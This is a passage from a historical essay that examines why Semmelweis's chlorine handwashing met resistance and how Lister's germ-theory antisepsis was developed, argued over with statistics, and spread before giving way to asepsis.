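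Levy thought the figures might be a statistical fluctuation, which was a fair objection, since they covered less than a year. He also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone. This was an objection to the mechanism, and a good one if the matter was dead, since a poison gets weaker when diluted. Semmelweis had no grounds to reply that the agent could multiply.

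Still, Levy's contemporaries knew that a trace of material could do great harm or good. A nick from a scalpel had killed Kolletschka, and vaccinators protected people from smallpox with a scratch. Even the Paris professor Dubois, who was sceptical about contagion, granted that a single putrid molecule might be enough. The gap Levy had found in the theory therefore gave him little reason to doubt the washing.

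Dubois had a more basic objection. Wieger quotes him as willing to believe that a sick woman might infect a healthy one directly, but not that a healthy person could carry the disease between them. Because that idea contradicted the accepted pathology, he wanted numerous and irrefutable proofs. This is the clearest example of a missing mechanism raising the standard of evidence. The principle is sound enough, since a claim that conflicts with much of what people think they know should need more support than one that fits.

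But doctors did not apply the principle evenly. Wieger complained that miasma was easy to accept because nobody asked for proof of it. Nobody had shown how the genius epidemicus killed a woman either, or why it would affect one clinic more than the other. If both explanations lacked a mechanism, that lack cannot fully explain why doctors preferred one of them. The atmospheric account was familiar, and it was vague enough to fit almost any pattern of deaths.

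### One cause for every case

Carl Braun had more direct experience of the chlorine washing than any other critic, because he took over Semmelweis's post in March 1849. In a passage that Sinclair translates, Braun described a severe epidemic that winter despite the washing. Semmelweis had been in charge for most of it, so nobody could blame it on a careless successor. In the summer, 29 of 1,818 women died (1.6 per cent), although students were still practising operations on corpses. In the following winter term, 77 of 1,888 died (4.1 per cent). Later, between January and March of one year, 10 to 12 per cent of the patients in the midwives' clinic died, though its students had little to do with corpses. Braun thought these facts "must completely annihilate" the idea that matter from corpses was to blame.

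His figure for March 1851 is probably misdated. In Sinclair's text, the first clinic lost over 7 per cent of its patients that month, but Semmelweis's book lists only two deaths there.

Braun's evidence shows that washing did not prevent every case, but not that it was useless, since mortality even in his bad winter was far lower than in the years before 1847. Semmelweis was vulnerable to this evidence because he held that decaying animal matter caused childbed fever "without a single exception", a claim that one counterexample could refute. To explain the deaths that continued despite washing, he added that the matter sometimes formed inside the mother's own body, from tissue left behind after the birth. He had almost no evidence for this "self-infection", and it could explain away any death that followed a proper wash.

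Braun listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever. "Cadaverous infection" was the twenty-eighth, though he gave it nearly a third of his discussion. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) explains why such a list seemed sensible. Doctors then defined most diseases by their symptoms or by the damage they found at autopsy, and many different causes can lead to the same symptoms. Semmelweis instead defined childbed fever by its cause, the absorption of decaying animal matter.

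To his readers this looked like a trick with words. Suppose a doctor says that smoke causes all coughs, and then defines a cough as a reaction to smoke. A patient coughing from a cold no longer has a "cough", but the doctor has discovered nothing about colds. Later doctors did define many infections by their cause, but by then they could look for the bacterium separately from the symptoms, whereas Semmelweis could detect decaying matter only by its smell.

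Jadraque and Carter conclude that everyone who responded to Semmelweis up to 1860, including those who accepted the washing, either rejected or misunderstood his claim that childbed fever had a single cause. The philosopher Zuzana Parusniková, to whom Lynøe and colleagues were replying, also treats this claim as the main reason for the resistance. It explains Braun's resistance very well, but not that of Klein or the Paris editors, who doubted that the washing had caused the fall in deaths.

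Another philosopher, Tulodziecki (2013), argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* that there is no puzzle about why doctors rejected Semmelweis for so long, because he was not the excellent reasoner her colleagues had thought. She also suggests that doctors distrusted him because he had already announced an "only cause" twice and been wrong. Kadar and Croft reply, more convincingly, that he never published those earlier versions and that Wieger's article of 1849 already included sources other than corpses.

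Her broader point has some merit, though. Semmelweis's figures could support the claim that washing prevents many deaths, but not that every case has the same cause. A reader who noticed this was right not to accept the second claim. However, this flaw in his argument for the theory did not weaken the evidence for washing.

### Guilt, politics and silence

An obstetrician who accepted Semmelweis's account also had to accept that he and his colleagues had killed a great many patients, and that midwives were safer. Lynøe and colleagues think this contributed more to the resistance than Semmelweis's claim of a single cause did. The clinic's records made the blame personal because the names of each woman's attendants hung above her bed, as Noakes and colleagues describe. Michaelis, the first professor to adopt the practice, killed himself after realising that he had infected his own niece.

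It is hard to tell how much shame contributed to the rejection, because critics do not usually give it as their reason and historians have to infer it. Michaelis felt guilty and accepted the theory anyway. Braun rejected the theory, yet wrote that it would be "the height of irresponsibility" to examine a woman with hands that still smelled of corpses. He probably would not have written that if his main aim had been to protect doctors from blame.

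Hospital politics explain Semmelweis's dismissal better than they explain the fate of his ideas. Klein was one of the older professors, who were close to the Habsburg government. Jadraque and Carter, following Lesky, describe how younger professors such as Skoda and Rokitansky used Semmelweis's results against Klein. Skoda persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission to examine the results. Klein protested because the faculty had left him off the commission, and the ministry stopped it before it began. Klein then refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment. Kadar (2019), in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)*, also stresses this quarrel and calls it a myth that flaws in Semmelweis's character led to the rejection of his work.

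Without the quarrel, the commission might have published the comparison that readers abroad never saw. But a quarrel in Vienna can't explain why Levy in Copenhagen and the editors in Paris were unconvinced.

Semmelweis did little to help his own case. In the preface to his book he wrote that he disliked controversy and had trusted that the truth would be accepted in time. Parusniková partly blames the rejection on his inability to communicate. Lynøe and colleagues think he chose to stay silent, and they count at least twenty directors and professors with whom he discussed the matter. He left the early announcements to friends and visitors, and did not begin publishing his own papers on the disease until 1857.

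When Semmelweis did argue in print, he was not persuasive. He told readers that Braun was wrong wherever Braun taught "something different from my teaching", and right wherever Braun agreed with him. After his book, he published open letters to individual opponents, and finally one to all professors of obstetrics.

### Would the washing have done better without the theory?

Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Semmelweis should have presented the washing as a "black box" procedure, reporting that doctors washed in chlorine and fewer women died, but making no claim about the mechanism.

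Their reasoning draws on the philosopher Donald Gillies, who applied Thomas Kuhn's ideas to the case. Kuhn held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework that determines which questions and answers make sense to them, and that they tend to blame the researcher when a result clashes with it. On this reading, citing "natural variation" was the normal response of doctors whose paradigm did not allow for Semmelweis's theory, and a procedure presented without a theory would have given them less to reject. Parusniková prefers Karl Popper, who thought that scientists advance by trying to refute their theories and can break out of a framework whenever they make the effort. Lynøe and colleagues find this too optimistic about how professors behave.

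Braun's conduct is the best evidence for the black-box proposal, because he attacked Semmelweis's theory for years while still taking precautions against contaminated hands. If Semmelweis had not claimed that childbed fever had a single cause, the two men would have had much less to argue about.

The Paris editorial counts against the idea that Semmelweis would have done better to drop his theory. The editors rejected the theory about corpses, but they also said that the fall in deaths might have had nothing to do with the washing. Dropping the theory would not have answered that second objection, and might have strengthened it, because people find a coincidence easier to believe in when nobody can suggest how one event would have led to the other.

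Semmelweis also needed a theory to run the clinic. Without one, he would have had to record the eleven deaths of October 1847 as a failure of chlorine and had no reason to extend the washing rule as he did. Even without an explanation, a rule that doctors must wash before touching a patient suggests that something is wrong with their hands.

### Washing without the theory

Chlorine was not new to obstetrics. Braun credited it to Litzmann, a professor in Kiel, who had recommended in 1844 that doctors wash often in chlorinated water to destroy any contagion they carried. Sinclair writes that British doctors had been taking such precautions for two generations by then.

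This helps to explain why the British were not very excited by the news from Vienna. Noakes and colleagues, citing the historian John Waller, add that maternity hospitals in Britain and France seldom had a morgue on the premises. A theory about corpses so seemed to describe a problem peculiar to Vienna, and it did not explain why women died of the fever at home. Semmelweis's full theory covered other sources too, but most people had heard only about the corpses.

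American readers took the results as support for contagion. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, which appeared in January 1852 and again that June, presented them as "overwhelming testimony" that doctors and attendants carry the disease from patient to patient. Semmelweis was not a contagionist, so the American editors had accepted his evidence on outcomes but used it to support a theory they already held.

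Ten years after Levy's article, his hospital in Copenhagen had also adopted part of the practice. The staff tried not to examine women in labour on the same day as an autopsy, but they took no other precautions beyond ordinary cleanliness. Sinclair quotes the remark that it was "very unusual" for them to use chlorine.

Doctors could therefore adopt the precautions without the theory, but their own theories affected which precautions they chose. A doctor who thought childbed fever was contagious would be wary after a case of it, but might see no danger in a patient with an infected knee. One who worried only about corpses would keep students away from women on dissection days, but might let them go from one living patient to another after only a quick rinse.

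### The deaths of 1854

The records don't show the sudden rise in women's deaths that, in the popular story, followed Vienna's dismissal of Semmelweis. A teaching page called *Antiseptic Procedures* says the death rate rose tenfold after his removal.

Jadraque and Carter calculated how many women would have died in the first clinic from April 1849 to December 1853 if the death rate had stayed at 2.19 per cent, its level during Semmelweis's twenty-two months of handwashing. Under Braun, 66 more women died than that (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 122). If mortality had returned to its 1846 level, the excess would have been about 2,208. In Braun's best twelve months, from April 1850 to March 1851, 45 of 3,810 women died, or 1.2 per cent, which is as good as Semmelweis's result for 1848.

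Jadraque and Carter infer that Braun kept up the washing conscientiously, and he did claim to have supervised it strictly in both clinics. But in the passage Sinclair translates, he also reported that students' hands still smelled of corpses after they washed in chlorine, so he gave up disinfection and banned students from examining women on any day they had handled a body. The low death rate therefore doesn't show which precaution was effective.

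The serious relapse came in 1854, when 9.1 per cent of the women in the first clinic died. Carl's brother Gustav, who also opposed the theory, had become the assistant the year before. Lynøe and colleagues note that chlorine washing was still the rule in principle. Semmelweis suspected that the brothers' contempt for his ideas had led the students to ignore the rule.

He may well have been right. Sinclair describes students in a later class hurrying to the labour room after a token wash in cold water, and all dipping their fingers into the same bowl of weak disinfectant. A hospital can keep such a rule for years after people stop taking it seriously. But nobody recorded how well the students washed in 1854, so the deaths that year are poor evidence that stopping the washing brings the disease back. By 1858 the death rate had fallen to about 2 per cent, although Carl Braun, by then the professor,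 was still unconvinced by Semmelweis.

Mortality rose again under him, to 7.7 per cent in the first clinic. Sinclair recounts that the ministry intervened one November, barring students from examining patients for the whole month, suspending operations on corpses and introducing isolation. By 1881, after the discovery of the streptococcus, Braun was writing that many cases had proved that infectious matter could be carried to patients.

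### The "Semmelweis reflex"

Writers on psychology and management now use Semmelweis's name for a general human failing. In the blog post *Expert Skeptics Suckered Again*, Sutton (2017) defines the "Semmelweis reflex" as a reflex-like tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs, and calls the story behind it a myth. *Antiseptic Procedures* uses the term for the irrational rejection of the very obvious.

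Reflexive rejection of evidence is a poor description of how Semmelweis's critics responded. His conclusion was not obvious to someone who had read only Hebra's two percentages or Wieger's one-clinic table. Levy, Braun and the Paris editors gave reasons for their doubts, some of them good: the amount of matter said to cause the disease was puzzlingly small, a fall in mortality after a change does not prove that the change caused it, and childbed fever did not behave as if corpses were its only source. Several critics also took precautions that Semmelweis would have approved of, which would be odd if they were rejecting his evidence by reflex.

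Klein comes closest to fitting the term. He had the figures for both clinics and watched the gap between them disappear, yet he kept calling it natural variation while he fought off an inquiry. Even his resistance may have had as much to do with the feud with the younger professors as with any attachment to old beliefs.

People also apply the label after they know who was right, and a crank with worthless evidence can accuse his critics of the reflex as easily as Semmelweis could have. To judge whether a rejection is unreasonable, one still has to examine the evidence the critics had and what they said about it.

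## What did germ theory contribute to Lister's method?

Germ theory led Lister to blame infection on living germs, and he spent more than twenty years improving his methods against them. Because germs can multiply, he could have answered Carl Levy's objection that a trace of matter was too little to kill. But the theory did not give him good evidence that his patients survived because of the treatment, and part of what he took from it was wrong.

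### From fermentation to fractures

Lister started by asking why a broken bone was so much more dangerous when the skin was torn. In the first of his 1867 articles, reprinted in *The Collected Papers of Joseph, Baron Lister* (1909), he argued that air reached the spilled blood around the bone and made it rot. He believed the rotting blood irritated the tissues, produced pus and poisoned the patient.

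Before Pasteur, most people thought that oxygen caused the rotting in wounds. No dressing could keep oxygen out, so this idea had no practical use. Pasteur's work attributed the rotting to living particles in the air rather than to any of its gases, which meant that a surgeon could let the air in as long as he killed the particles.

Lister also had an observation from surgery that fitted germ theory. When a broken rib punctures the lung without breaking the skin, air leaks continually into the chest but no pus forms, whereas the chest fills with pus when a wound through its wall stays open. If oxygen caused the pus, it should form in both cases. Lister suggested that the lung's narrow, winding, mucus-lined tubes filter germs out of the air before it reaches the chest cavity.

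Lister needed something that would kill germs without destroying too much flesh. In 1864 he had read that the town of Carlisle was adding a little carbolic acid to its sewage. The acid removed the smell from the fields where the sewage went, and reportedly killed the parasites of the cattle that grazed there. Germ theory had narrowed down what sort of substance to look for, but he learned of carbolic acid from a report on sewage treatment.

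### Greenlees and the other ten

Lister first tried the acid on a broken leg in March 1865. It failed, and he put this down to "improper management".

James Greenlees was admitted that August after the wheel of an empty cart ran over his left leg, making a wound an inch and a half long. On Lister's instructions, the house surgeon, Dr Macfee, laid a piece of lint dipped in carbolic acid on the wound, put the leg in splints and left it alone for four days. Lister then found slight redness but no pus. He changed to a weak mixture of the acid in water, then to one in olive oil because the watery dressing was taking the skin off. After six weeks the broken bones had joined, and two days later the wound had healed. Lister admitted that this was a favourable case and might have done well under ordinary treatment.

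The articles record one death and one amputation among the eleven patients of 1867, and Michaleas and colleagues count them the same way, though some later accounts give two deaths. The man who died was a fifty-seven-year-old quarry labourer whose thigh had been broken by falling stone. He seemed to be recovering, but after more than three months a sharp piece of bone wore a hole in an artery and he bled to death. The man who lost his leg, Patrick F., had been healing well when Lister left Glasgow for some weeks. His sore then developed hospital gangrene, an infection that ate rapidly through wounds in crowded wards.

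Michaleas and colleagues also describe the other nine as free of infection, which overstates the results. Charles F., aged seven, had repeated attacks of gangrene and spent more than eight months in the hospital, though he kept a leg that most surgeons would have amputated. Another boy had an abscess containing eight ounces of pus.

The total of eleven cases also needs qualifying. Lister did not include the failure of March 1865 among his numbered cases, and he left out two small fractures that healed without trouble. Four of the eleven were his colleagues' patients, and the last patient was still in bed when the article went to press. The historian David Hamilton, who later went through the infirmary's annual reports, suspects that Lister chose which cases to report.

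Lister still drew firm conclusions from these cases. He wrote that Patrick F.'s case was "perfectly conclusive" evidence for the acid, although the man had lost his leg. He argued that no deep pus had formed in the first fortnight, when an untreated wound would have been full of it, and that the gangrene came after the acid had been stopped. This makes sense to someone who already accepts germ theory, but a sceptic would see that Lister could count the treatment as a success even when the patient needed an amputation.

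### Killing the germs and keeping them out

By August 1867, when Lister read a paper to the British Medical Association in Dublin, he had divided the work into two tasks. The first was to destroy any germs that had entered the wound since the accident, which he did by using forceps to push a rag soaked in undiluted carbolic acid into every corner of it. The second was to keep new germs out. Lister wrote in *Antiseptic Principle Of The Practice Of Surgery* (Lister, 1867) that once the acid inside had washed away, rot could spread into the wound along the stream of blood and fluid that oozed out in the first few days.

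Lister's first barrier was a crust of blood, lint and acid under a small tin cap. It worked on moderate wounds, but large wounds bled so much that the crust had to reach well beyond their edges, where the strong acid burned healthy skin. So he mixed chalk with one part acid in four parts boiled linseed oil to make a putty weak enough to spread over as much skin as he liked. The putty also held a reserve of acid, which a sheet of tin on top kept from evaporating.

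Worboys draws attention to how Lister's dressings failed one after another and how he worked out what to change. Germ theory helped him diagnose the failures. For example, James W., aged ten, had caught his arm in a factory belt. A discharge appeared on the fourth day, and Lister assumed that the acid was too weak and applied more. The discharge increased. Since the arm was painless and the swelling was going down, he concluded that the acid itself was irritating the surface and producing the pus.

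Lister could explain why pus caused by the acid mattered less than pus caused by rotting. Acid acts only where the surgeon puts it, and every drop of fluid dilutes it, whereas rot spreads by itself and gets stronger. A surgeon who saw pus under the putty should therefore leave the dressing on if the patient was otherwise well, although he had been trained to take it off and apply a poultice.

Lister treated abscesses differently. He believed that unbroken skin had usually kept germs out, so he put no acid inside. He hung a rag dipped in carbolic oil over the abscess, cut beneath it with a knife dipped in the same oil, and let the pus run out under the rag. Knives and fingers could carry germs just as air could. Michaleas and colleagues report that he told surgeons to wash their hands and instruments in a 5 per cent solution before and after an operation. He also matched the strength of the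 acid to the danger. By 1870 he was syringing accident wounds with one part acid to twenty parts water, but used half that strength on fresh surgical cuts, where dirt had not had time to lodge.

Dressings also gave Lister one of his better arguments for the theory. He covered open sores with cotton wool loaded with carbolic vapour. The vapour all escaped within a day or two, but the fluid underneath stayed free of rot long afterwards. If the fluid soaked through to the outside of the wool, however, the whole dressing could rot within twenty-four hours. Dry cotton wool lets gases through but blocks dust, so he reasoned that something in the dust must cause the rotting, and that it could spread through wet wool by growing there.

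The experiment could not prove that the dust was alive, and Lister did not insist that it was. In late 1867 he had warned that surgeons without a firm belief in germ theory would keep making blunders, but in 1871 he told a meeting in Plymouth, "I do not ask you to believe that the septic particles are organisms." His listeners needed to accept only that the particles multiplied and that certain chemicals stopped them. Worboys quotes an 1875 footnote in which Lister wrote that a lifeless ferment with the power to multiply would call for exactly the same treatment.

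### Sixteen deaths before, six after

For two and a half years Lister published cases but no comparison of death rates. In 1870 he compared amputations in his Glasgow wards before and after he brought the antiseptic system into general use there.

| Period | Amputations | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 and 1866, before antisepsis | 35 | 16 | 45.7% |
| 1867 to 1869, with antisepsis | 40 | 6 | 15.0% |

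Lister thought these numbers too small for a satisfactory statistical comparison. A modern test would have encouraged him. Altogether 22 of the 75 patients died, or 29.3 per cent. If the risk had been the same in both periods, we would expect about 10.3 deaths in the first and 11.7 in the second, so each count is off by 5.7. The chi-square test squares that gap, divides it by the expected number, and adds up the results for deaths and survivors in both periods:

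5.73²/10.27 + 5.73²/11.73 + 5.73²/24.73 + 5.73²/28.27 ≈ 8.5

With a constant risk, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a thousand.

The result is statistically significant, but the test does not account for deaths from infection coming in clusters, as they did in Vienna. More importantly, the test cannot show what caused the improvement. Lister was using a historical control, and other things had changed besides the use of carbolic acid.

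One other change was to the ground just outside the ground-floor wards. Workmen looking for a foul drain found the coffins of people who had died in the 1849 cholera epidemic buried there, a few inches below the surface. The managers had carbolic acid and quicklime poured over the coffins, added a layer of earth, and replaced a high wall with railings to let the air through.

Lister had good evidence against general hygiene as the explanation for his results. His wards had gone nine months without a case of hospital gangrene, erysipelas (a spreading infection of the skin) or pyaemia (blood poisoning that scatters abscesses through the body). Over roughly the same period, the managers had closed another surgeon's ward, across a passage twelve feet wide, because so many patients had died there. Lister had also become laxer about other hygiene measures. He let the nurses put two children in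 one bed and light only one of the two fires that ventilated each ward in summer, and nobody had done the annual cleaning for three years.

Lister thought amputations of the arm were the fairest test, because they seldom caused death from shock or blood loss. Six of twelve such patients died in the earlier period and one of twelve in the later. With so few patients, an exact test gives a probability of about 7 per cent that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the underlying death rate had not changed, which misses the usual 5 per cent standard. Hamilton calculated death rates for arm amputations in the whole infirmary, which can be compared with Lister's own.

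| Year | Whole infirmary, mortality | Lister's wards, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 25% | 4 of 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | no figures |
| 1866 | 35% | 2 of 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| 1868 | 59% | 0 of 3 |
| 1869 | 34% | 1 of 6 |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same cases. Hamilton counted amputations carried out soon after an injury, while Lister included diseased limbs, and Lister's patients are also part of the infirmary's total. The comparison still helps Lister in one way, because his results improved as the infirmary's got much worse, and so didn't just reflect a general improvement at the infirmary.

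Including 1865 could have removed much of the contrast between Lister's earlier and later mortality. He wrote that the records for that year were "unfortunately imperfect", and it was the infirmary's best year in the table. Nothing shows that he was hiding anything. But if his wards had 17 amputations of all kinds in 1865, as they did in 1864, and two of those patients died, the earlier mortality would drop from 46 to 35 per cent, and the chi-square test's p-value would rise from 0.004 to about 0.03. With only one death, the p-value would be about 0.05.

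The infirmary had many such years. Its mortality after arm amputations ranged from zero to 30 per cent around 1845, peaked at 65 to 75 per cent in the mid-1850s, and ranged from 12 to 50 per cent in the early 1860s. Hospital epidemics came and went, so a surgeon who tried something new after a bad year had a fair chance of seeing an improvement whatever he did. Lister had run his wards since 1861 but started his table in 1864. He may have had an innocent reason, since this gave him three years on either side of the change, but the table is too short to show how mortality rose and fell before then.

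Hamilton attributes the long decline in deaths to better nutrition. Mortality after arm amputations fell slowly and unevenly, to about 15 per cent by 1895, with no sudden drop in 1867. In the same decades Glasgow had fewer deaths from typhus, its hospitals admitted fewer people with the skin ulcers that go with a poor diet, and real wages in Britain rose. Better-fed patients probably resisted infection better. But nutrition improves slowly, so it can hardly explain why one surgeon's wards improved within a year or two while the rest of the building got worse.

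On balance the figures support Lister, largely because of how his neighbours' patients fared, which he left out of his table. They are still far weaker evidence than Semmelweis's figures.

### Why Lister preferred cases to statistics

Lister's table of 1870 was an exception to his usual practice of not compiling statistics. When colleagues produced their own figures and pressed him for his, he told them that compiling them was a waste of his time. The historian Thomas Schlich examines this attitude in *No Time for Statistics* (2020). According to a summary from McGill University, where Schlich is a professor, Lister relied on case histories combined with laboratory results, and Schlich thinks this made sense in its context.

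Lister's treatment changed every few months, so a death rate for three years combined results from the tin cap, the putty and several strengths of acid. The kind of patient who still needed an amputation also changed, because Lister was now trying to save limbs that he would once have amputated immediately. A case history, unlike a death rate, could show him that rot had entered on the twenty-second day through a new opening at the edge of the crust, and so where to improve the next dressing.

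Lister did not object to controlled comparisons when he could get them. In December 1892 a colleague tested carbolic acid for him on sputum from patients with tuberculosis. Three guinea pigs received untreated sputum, and all developed swollen glands. Three others received sputum treated with the acid. The one whose sputum had been treated for a minute had slight swelling, and the two whose sputum had been treated for an hour or more appeared healthy. Six animals were enough to convince Lister because, unlike patients with crushed legs, they differed in hardly anything but the acid.

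Relying on cases had a serious drawback, though, because any failure could be attributed to a mistake. Two patients in Lister's wards developed pyaemia during the three antiseptic years. He blamed "mismanagement" for one, and for the other a new house surgeon who had left a crushed hand without proper treatment overnight. He may have been right both times, but if every failure is explained this way, none can count against the method. A treatment is also less useful if it works only in expert hands, and death rates from many hospitals would have shown how well antisepsis worked in ordinary practice. Lister worried that surgeons who tried it carelessly would push up the death rate, but that was a good reason to collect the figures, since they would show how much the results depended on the surgeon's care.

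### The wrong germs and the end of the spray

Lister's theory was about germs of putrefaction in general. He assumed that a wound was safe if it did not rot, and he checked for rot by smell. When pus had no smell, as in the case of a boy with an eight-ounce abscess, he concluded that germs had not caused it and that bruising probably had. By 1893 he was describing a particular bacterium, *Staphylococcus pyogenes aureus*, as a very common cause of pus. It can cause pus that does not smell, so he may well have misread some of his early cases. Semmelweis had made much the same mistake when he relied on smell to judge whether a doctor's hands were clean.

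Lister broke with the past less than his admirers suggested. In keeping with miasma theory, he believed that foul wounds gave off "putrid exhalations" that poisoned the air of the whole ward, and he dressed minor sores with antiseptics partly to keep that air pure.

Lister's most serious error was about the route of infection. He thought the air was the main danger, so in 1871 he began to operate in a mist of carbolic acid. Michaleas and colleagues describe a series of machines that began with a small hand-held device, then a foot pump, then a long-handled apparatus on a tripod, nicknamed the "donkey engine", and finally a steam spray. At one part carbolic acid in forty, the mist roughened Lister's hands, so he diluted it to one in a hundred.

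Lister gave up the spray in 1887 and told a congress in Berlin three years later that he felt "ashamed" of having recommended it for killing germs in the air. One of his two arguments was that a cone of spray widens as it travels and keeps drawing in fresh air, so many of the germs in it have only just arrived. The droplets touch these germs far too briefly to kill them.

The second part came from his patients. When he drained pus from the cavity around a lung, he used to cover the opening with a wet antiseptic cloth that worked as a valve and kept air out. Once he had the spray, he trusted it and stopped using the cloth, so ward air passed in and out of the chest. This was false reassurance, the added risk people take because they believe a measure protects them more than it does. Yet these patients did no worse. Germs were getting in alive and doing no harm, so the air could not be as dangerous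 as he had thought. His laboratory work supported this conclusion, because he had found that germs in the form in which they float in the air grow poorly in healthy blood and serum. The Russian zoologist Élie Metchnikoff had meanwhile shown that certain cells in the body eat bacteria.

From outcomes alone, Lister could have seen that fewer patients died under his set of measures, but he would have had little idea which measures he could drop. His theory was wrong about the air, but it specified what the spray was supposed to do, so he could check whether the spray did it and whether it needed doing at all. He also noticed that the mist had helped in a way he hadn't intended, because it kept wetting the surgeon's hands and everything near the wound with antiseptic. When he stopped spraying, he surrounded the wound with towels soaked in antiseptic for the same purpose. By 1890 he suspected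 that surgeons could also stop washing out wounds with antiseptic if they kept their hands, instruments and sponges free of germs, but he had not yet dared to try this on a large scale.

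## How did antisepsis spread while surgeons disagreed about germs?

British surgeons took up Lister's method gradually during the 1870s, many without accepting his account of why it worked. Pennington (1995), in *Listerism, its Decline and its Persistence*, judges that it was widely established in Britain by the early 1880s. His indicator is osteotomy, in which a surgeon cuts through a bone to correct a deformity. This leaves a broken bone under an open wound, much like a compound fracture, so few surgeons would have done it routinely unless they trusted themselves to prevent infection. The argument lasted longer, and Brown (2022), in *The ‘New World of Surgery’*, dates its end to the mid-1880s at the earliest. In 1895 the Oxford surgeon Horatio Symonds, in *The Progress of Surgery in the Last Twenty-Five Years*, said he no longer heard of any opposition.

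### London and Leeds

In 1868 and 1869 *The Lancet* printed reports on the carbolic treatment from thirteen surgeons at ten large London hospitals. According to the historian Ulrich Tröhler (James Lind Library, 2014), some were enthusiastic, some had given the treatment up as useless or meddlesome, and some preferred zinc chloride. They described single cases in vague terms and gave no numbers, so readers could not tell whether the surgeons who abandoned the treatment had worse results than the others or had just applied the dressings carelessly.

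At the British Medical Association's 1869 meeting in Leeds, the senior local surgeon, Thomas Nunneley, attacked antisepsis. He rejected germ theory and said that his colleagues had tried Lister's methods and dropped them. Lister replied by quoting a letter from one of those colleagues, T. Pridgin Teale, who said that surgeons in Leeds had as much confidence in the treatment as ever. Nunneley also had to admit that he had never tried the treatment.

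Teale clearly won that exchange, but he excused failures just as Lister did. Worboys quotes him telling Lister that any failures "may fairly be attributed to imperfections in carrying out your *rules*".

Many surgeons objected less to carbolic acid than to the idea that outside germs explained everything. As Brown describes, they had long believed that a patient's constitution and state of mind affected recovery. John Leeson, who was at St Thomas' Hospital in the early 1870s, recalled that doctors took a high fever after an operation as a sign of a "sanguineous temperament" and a smooth recovery as a sign of a "phlegmatic" one. Because they inferred the temperament from the result, no result could disprove the theory.

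In 1879 William Savory, a surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, objected with better reason that Lister had still not produced comparative figures to show that his approach was better than others. Lister had published a small table of amputations nine years earlier, but it compared results in his wards with earlier results there, not with those of other methods in use at the time. Savory's colleague George Callender had argued in 1873, from 200 operations, that cleanliness did better than antisepsis. Lister answered that statistics "can be made to prove anything or nothing".

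### A method that surgeons could copy

Lister had meanwhile made it easier for doubters to use his method. In a footnote to an address he gave in Edinburgh in August 1875, he said they could think of the septic material as a lifeless ferment, as long as they accepted that it could multiply, because the treatment would be the same. He complained that people often thought they had refuted the practice when they had only questioned the strict truth of germ theory.

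Lister gave up only the claim that the agent was alive, which his colleagues disputed most. His dressings still depended on the rest of the theory. A surgeon who blamed temperament or oxygen would have had no reason to cover the wound with carbolic putty.

Worboys argues that Lister also spread his method by showing people exactly how to use it. At the Edinburgh meeting he operated in front of other surgeons from start to finish, and the printed version reported how the patients had done since. In the decade after his first articles, he described thirty-six more cases in detail. His instructions read like recipes, with the rag for an abscess dressing measured in inches and the carbolic oil in teaspoonfuls. In 1882 Lister's assistant William Watson Cheyne published a manual that included pictures of the surgeon's hands at work.

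Critics found all this tedious and said Lister's constant changes proved that his earlier versions had been defective. Worboys sides with Lister's followers, who saw the changes as improvements. The detail Lister gave let other surgeons copy his method, but the changes made it hard to tell whether a surgeon who reported bad results had tested it fairly.

Some surgeons were persuaded by seeing a single patient. Alexander Ogston of Aberdeen visited Lister in Edinburgh and Hector Cameron's wards in Glasgow, and later wrote that five minutes in the wards had convinced him. He saw a knee joint with a surgical wound but no inflammation. One case was enough because he expected an opened knee to become inflamed, often fatally. A single amputation that healed well would have been much weaker evidence, since more than half of amputation patients survived anyway.

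### Halle and Berlin

German surgeons took up antisepsis sooner than the British. Tröhler suggests that carbolic acid was already familiar on the Continent, since Jules Lemaire in France and Enrico Bottini in Italy had used it on wounds before Lister published. German and Swiss surgeons also seem to have accepted ideas from the laboratory more easily. There were exceptions, such as Rudolf Krönlein in Zürich, who claimed comparable success by leaving wounds open to fresh air.

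Germany also produced figures closer to what Savory was asking for. Richard von Volkmann ran the surgical clinic at Halle, which had a reputation for following antiseptic rules more strictly than any other. *Surgery*, an abstract published in an American journal in March 1879, summarises his report. His clinic had amputated limbs from 172 patients. Of the 139 patients whose cases he classed as uncomplicated, four died, or 2.9 per cent.

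Nineteen of the other thirty-three patients died, so mortality for the whole group was 23 out of 172, or 13.4 per cent, close to the rate Lister had reported from Glasgow. Some of Volkmann's exclusions were reasonable. Fifteen patients already had blood poisoning when they arrived, too late for antisepsis to prevent it. But he also excluded three patients who had died of what he considered unrelated illnesses, a category that by definition contained only deaths. One of the three had died of childbed fever after an abortion. Including these three raises the mortality rate for uncomplicated cases from 2.9 to 4.9 per cent, which was still very low for the time.

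Volkmann's results for compound fractures were even better. Symonds reports that twelve of fourteen such patients had died in his clinic before antisepsis, while none of seventy-five died afterwards. (The abstract of 1879 counts seventy-three.) If each patient had a 5 per cent chance of dying, all seventy-five would survive only about 2 per cent of the time (0.95⁷⁵ ≈ 0.02), so the true risk was probably lower. This was another historical control, and the clinic may have had a terrible run just before the change. But it is hard to see how better food or a lucky year could reduce mortality from 86 per cent to almost nothing. According to the abstract, Lister's supporters, who had relied on single cases until then, could now join the statistical argument with confidence.

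The German interest in germs also led surgeons away from carbolic acid. In 1881 Robert Koch tested it on pure cultures of bacteria. Anthrax spores survived for a week in a 2 per cent solution, which surgeons had expected to kill every germ within minutes. Even a 5 per cent solution, the strength Lister had recommended for washing wounds, took more than a day to kill them. Carbolic acid in oil, which Lister had used in many of his early dressings, had no effect. Spores are far tougher than the bacteria that usually infect wounds, so the acid was not useless. Still, Koch, a firm believer in germs, had produced better evidence against it than Nunneley had.

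Many surgeons switched to mercuric chloride, which killed spores in minutes but was very poisonous and reacted with metal instruments. Koch also found that steam at 100°C disinfected reliably. This was the basis of asepsis, in which surgeons keep germs away from the wound by sterilising whatever will touch it. Pennington thinks the main reasons for the change to asepsis were advances in bacteriology and the harm that antiseptics did to patients and surgeons. In Philadelphia in 1886, the gynaecologist Howard Kelly complained that antiseptics also gave false reassurance, because surgeons and their assistants tended to forget the principle behind them and put their faith in the chemicals.

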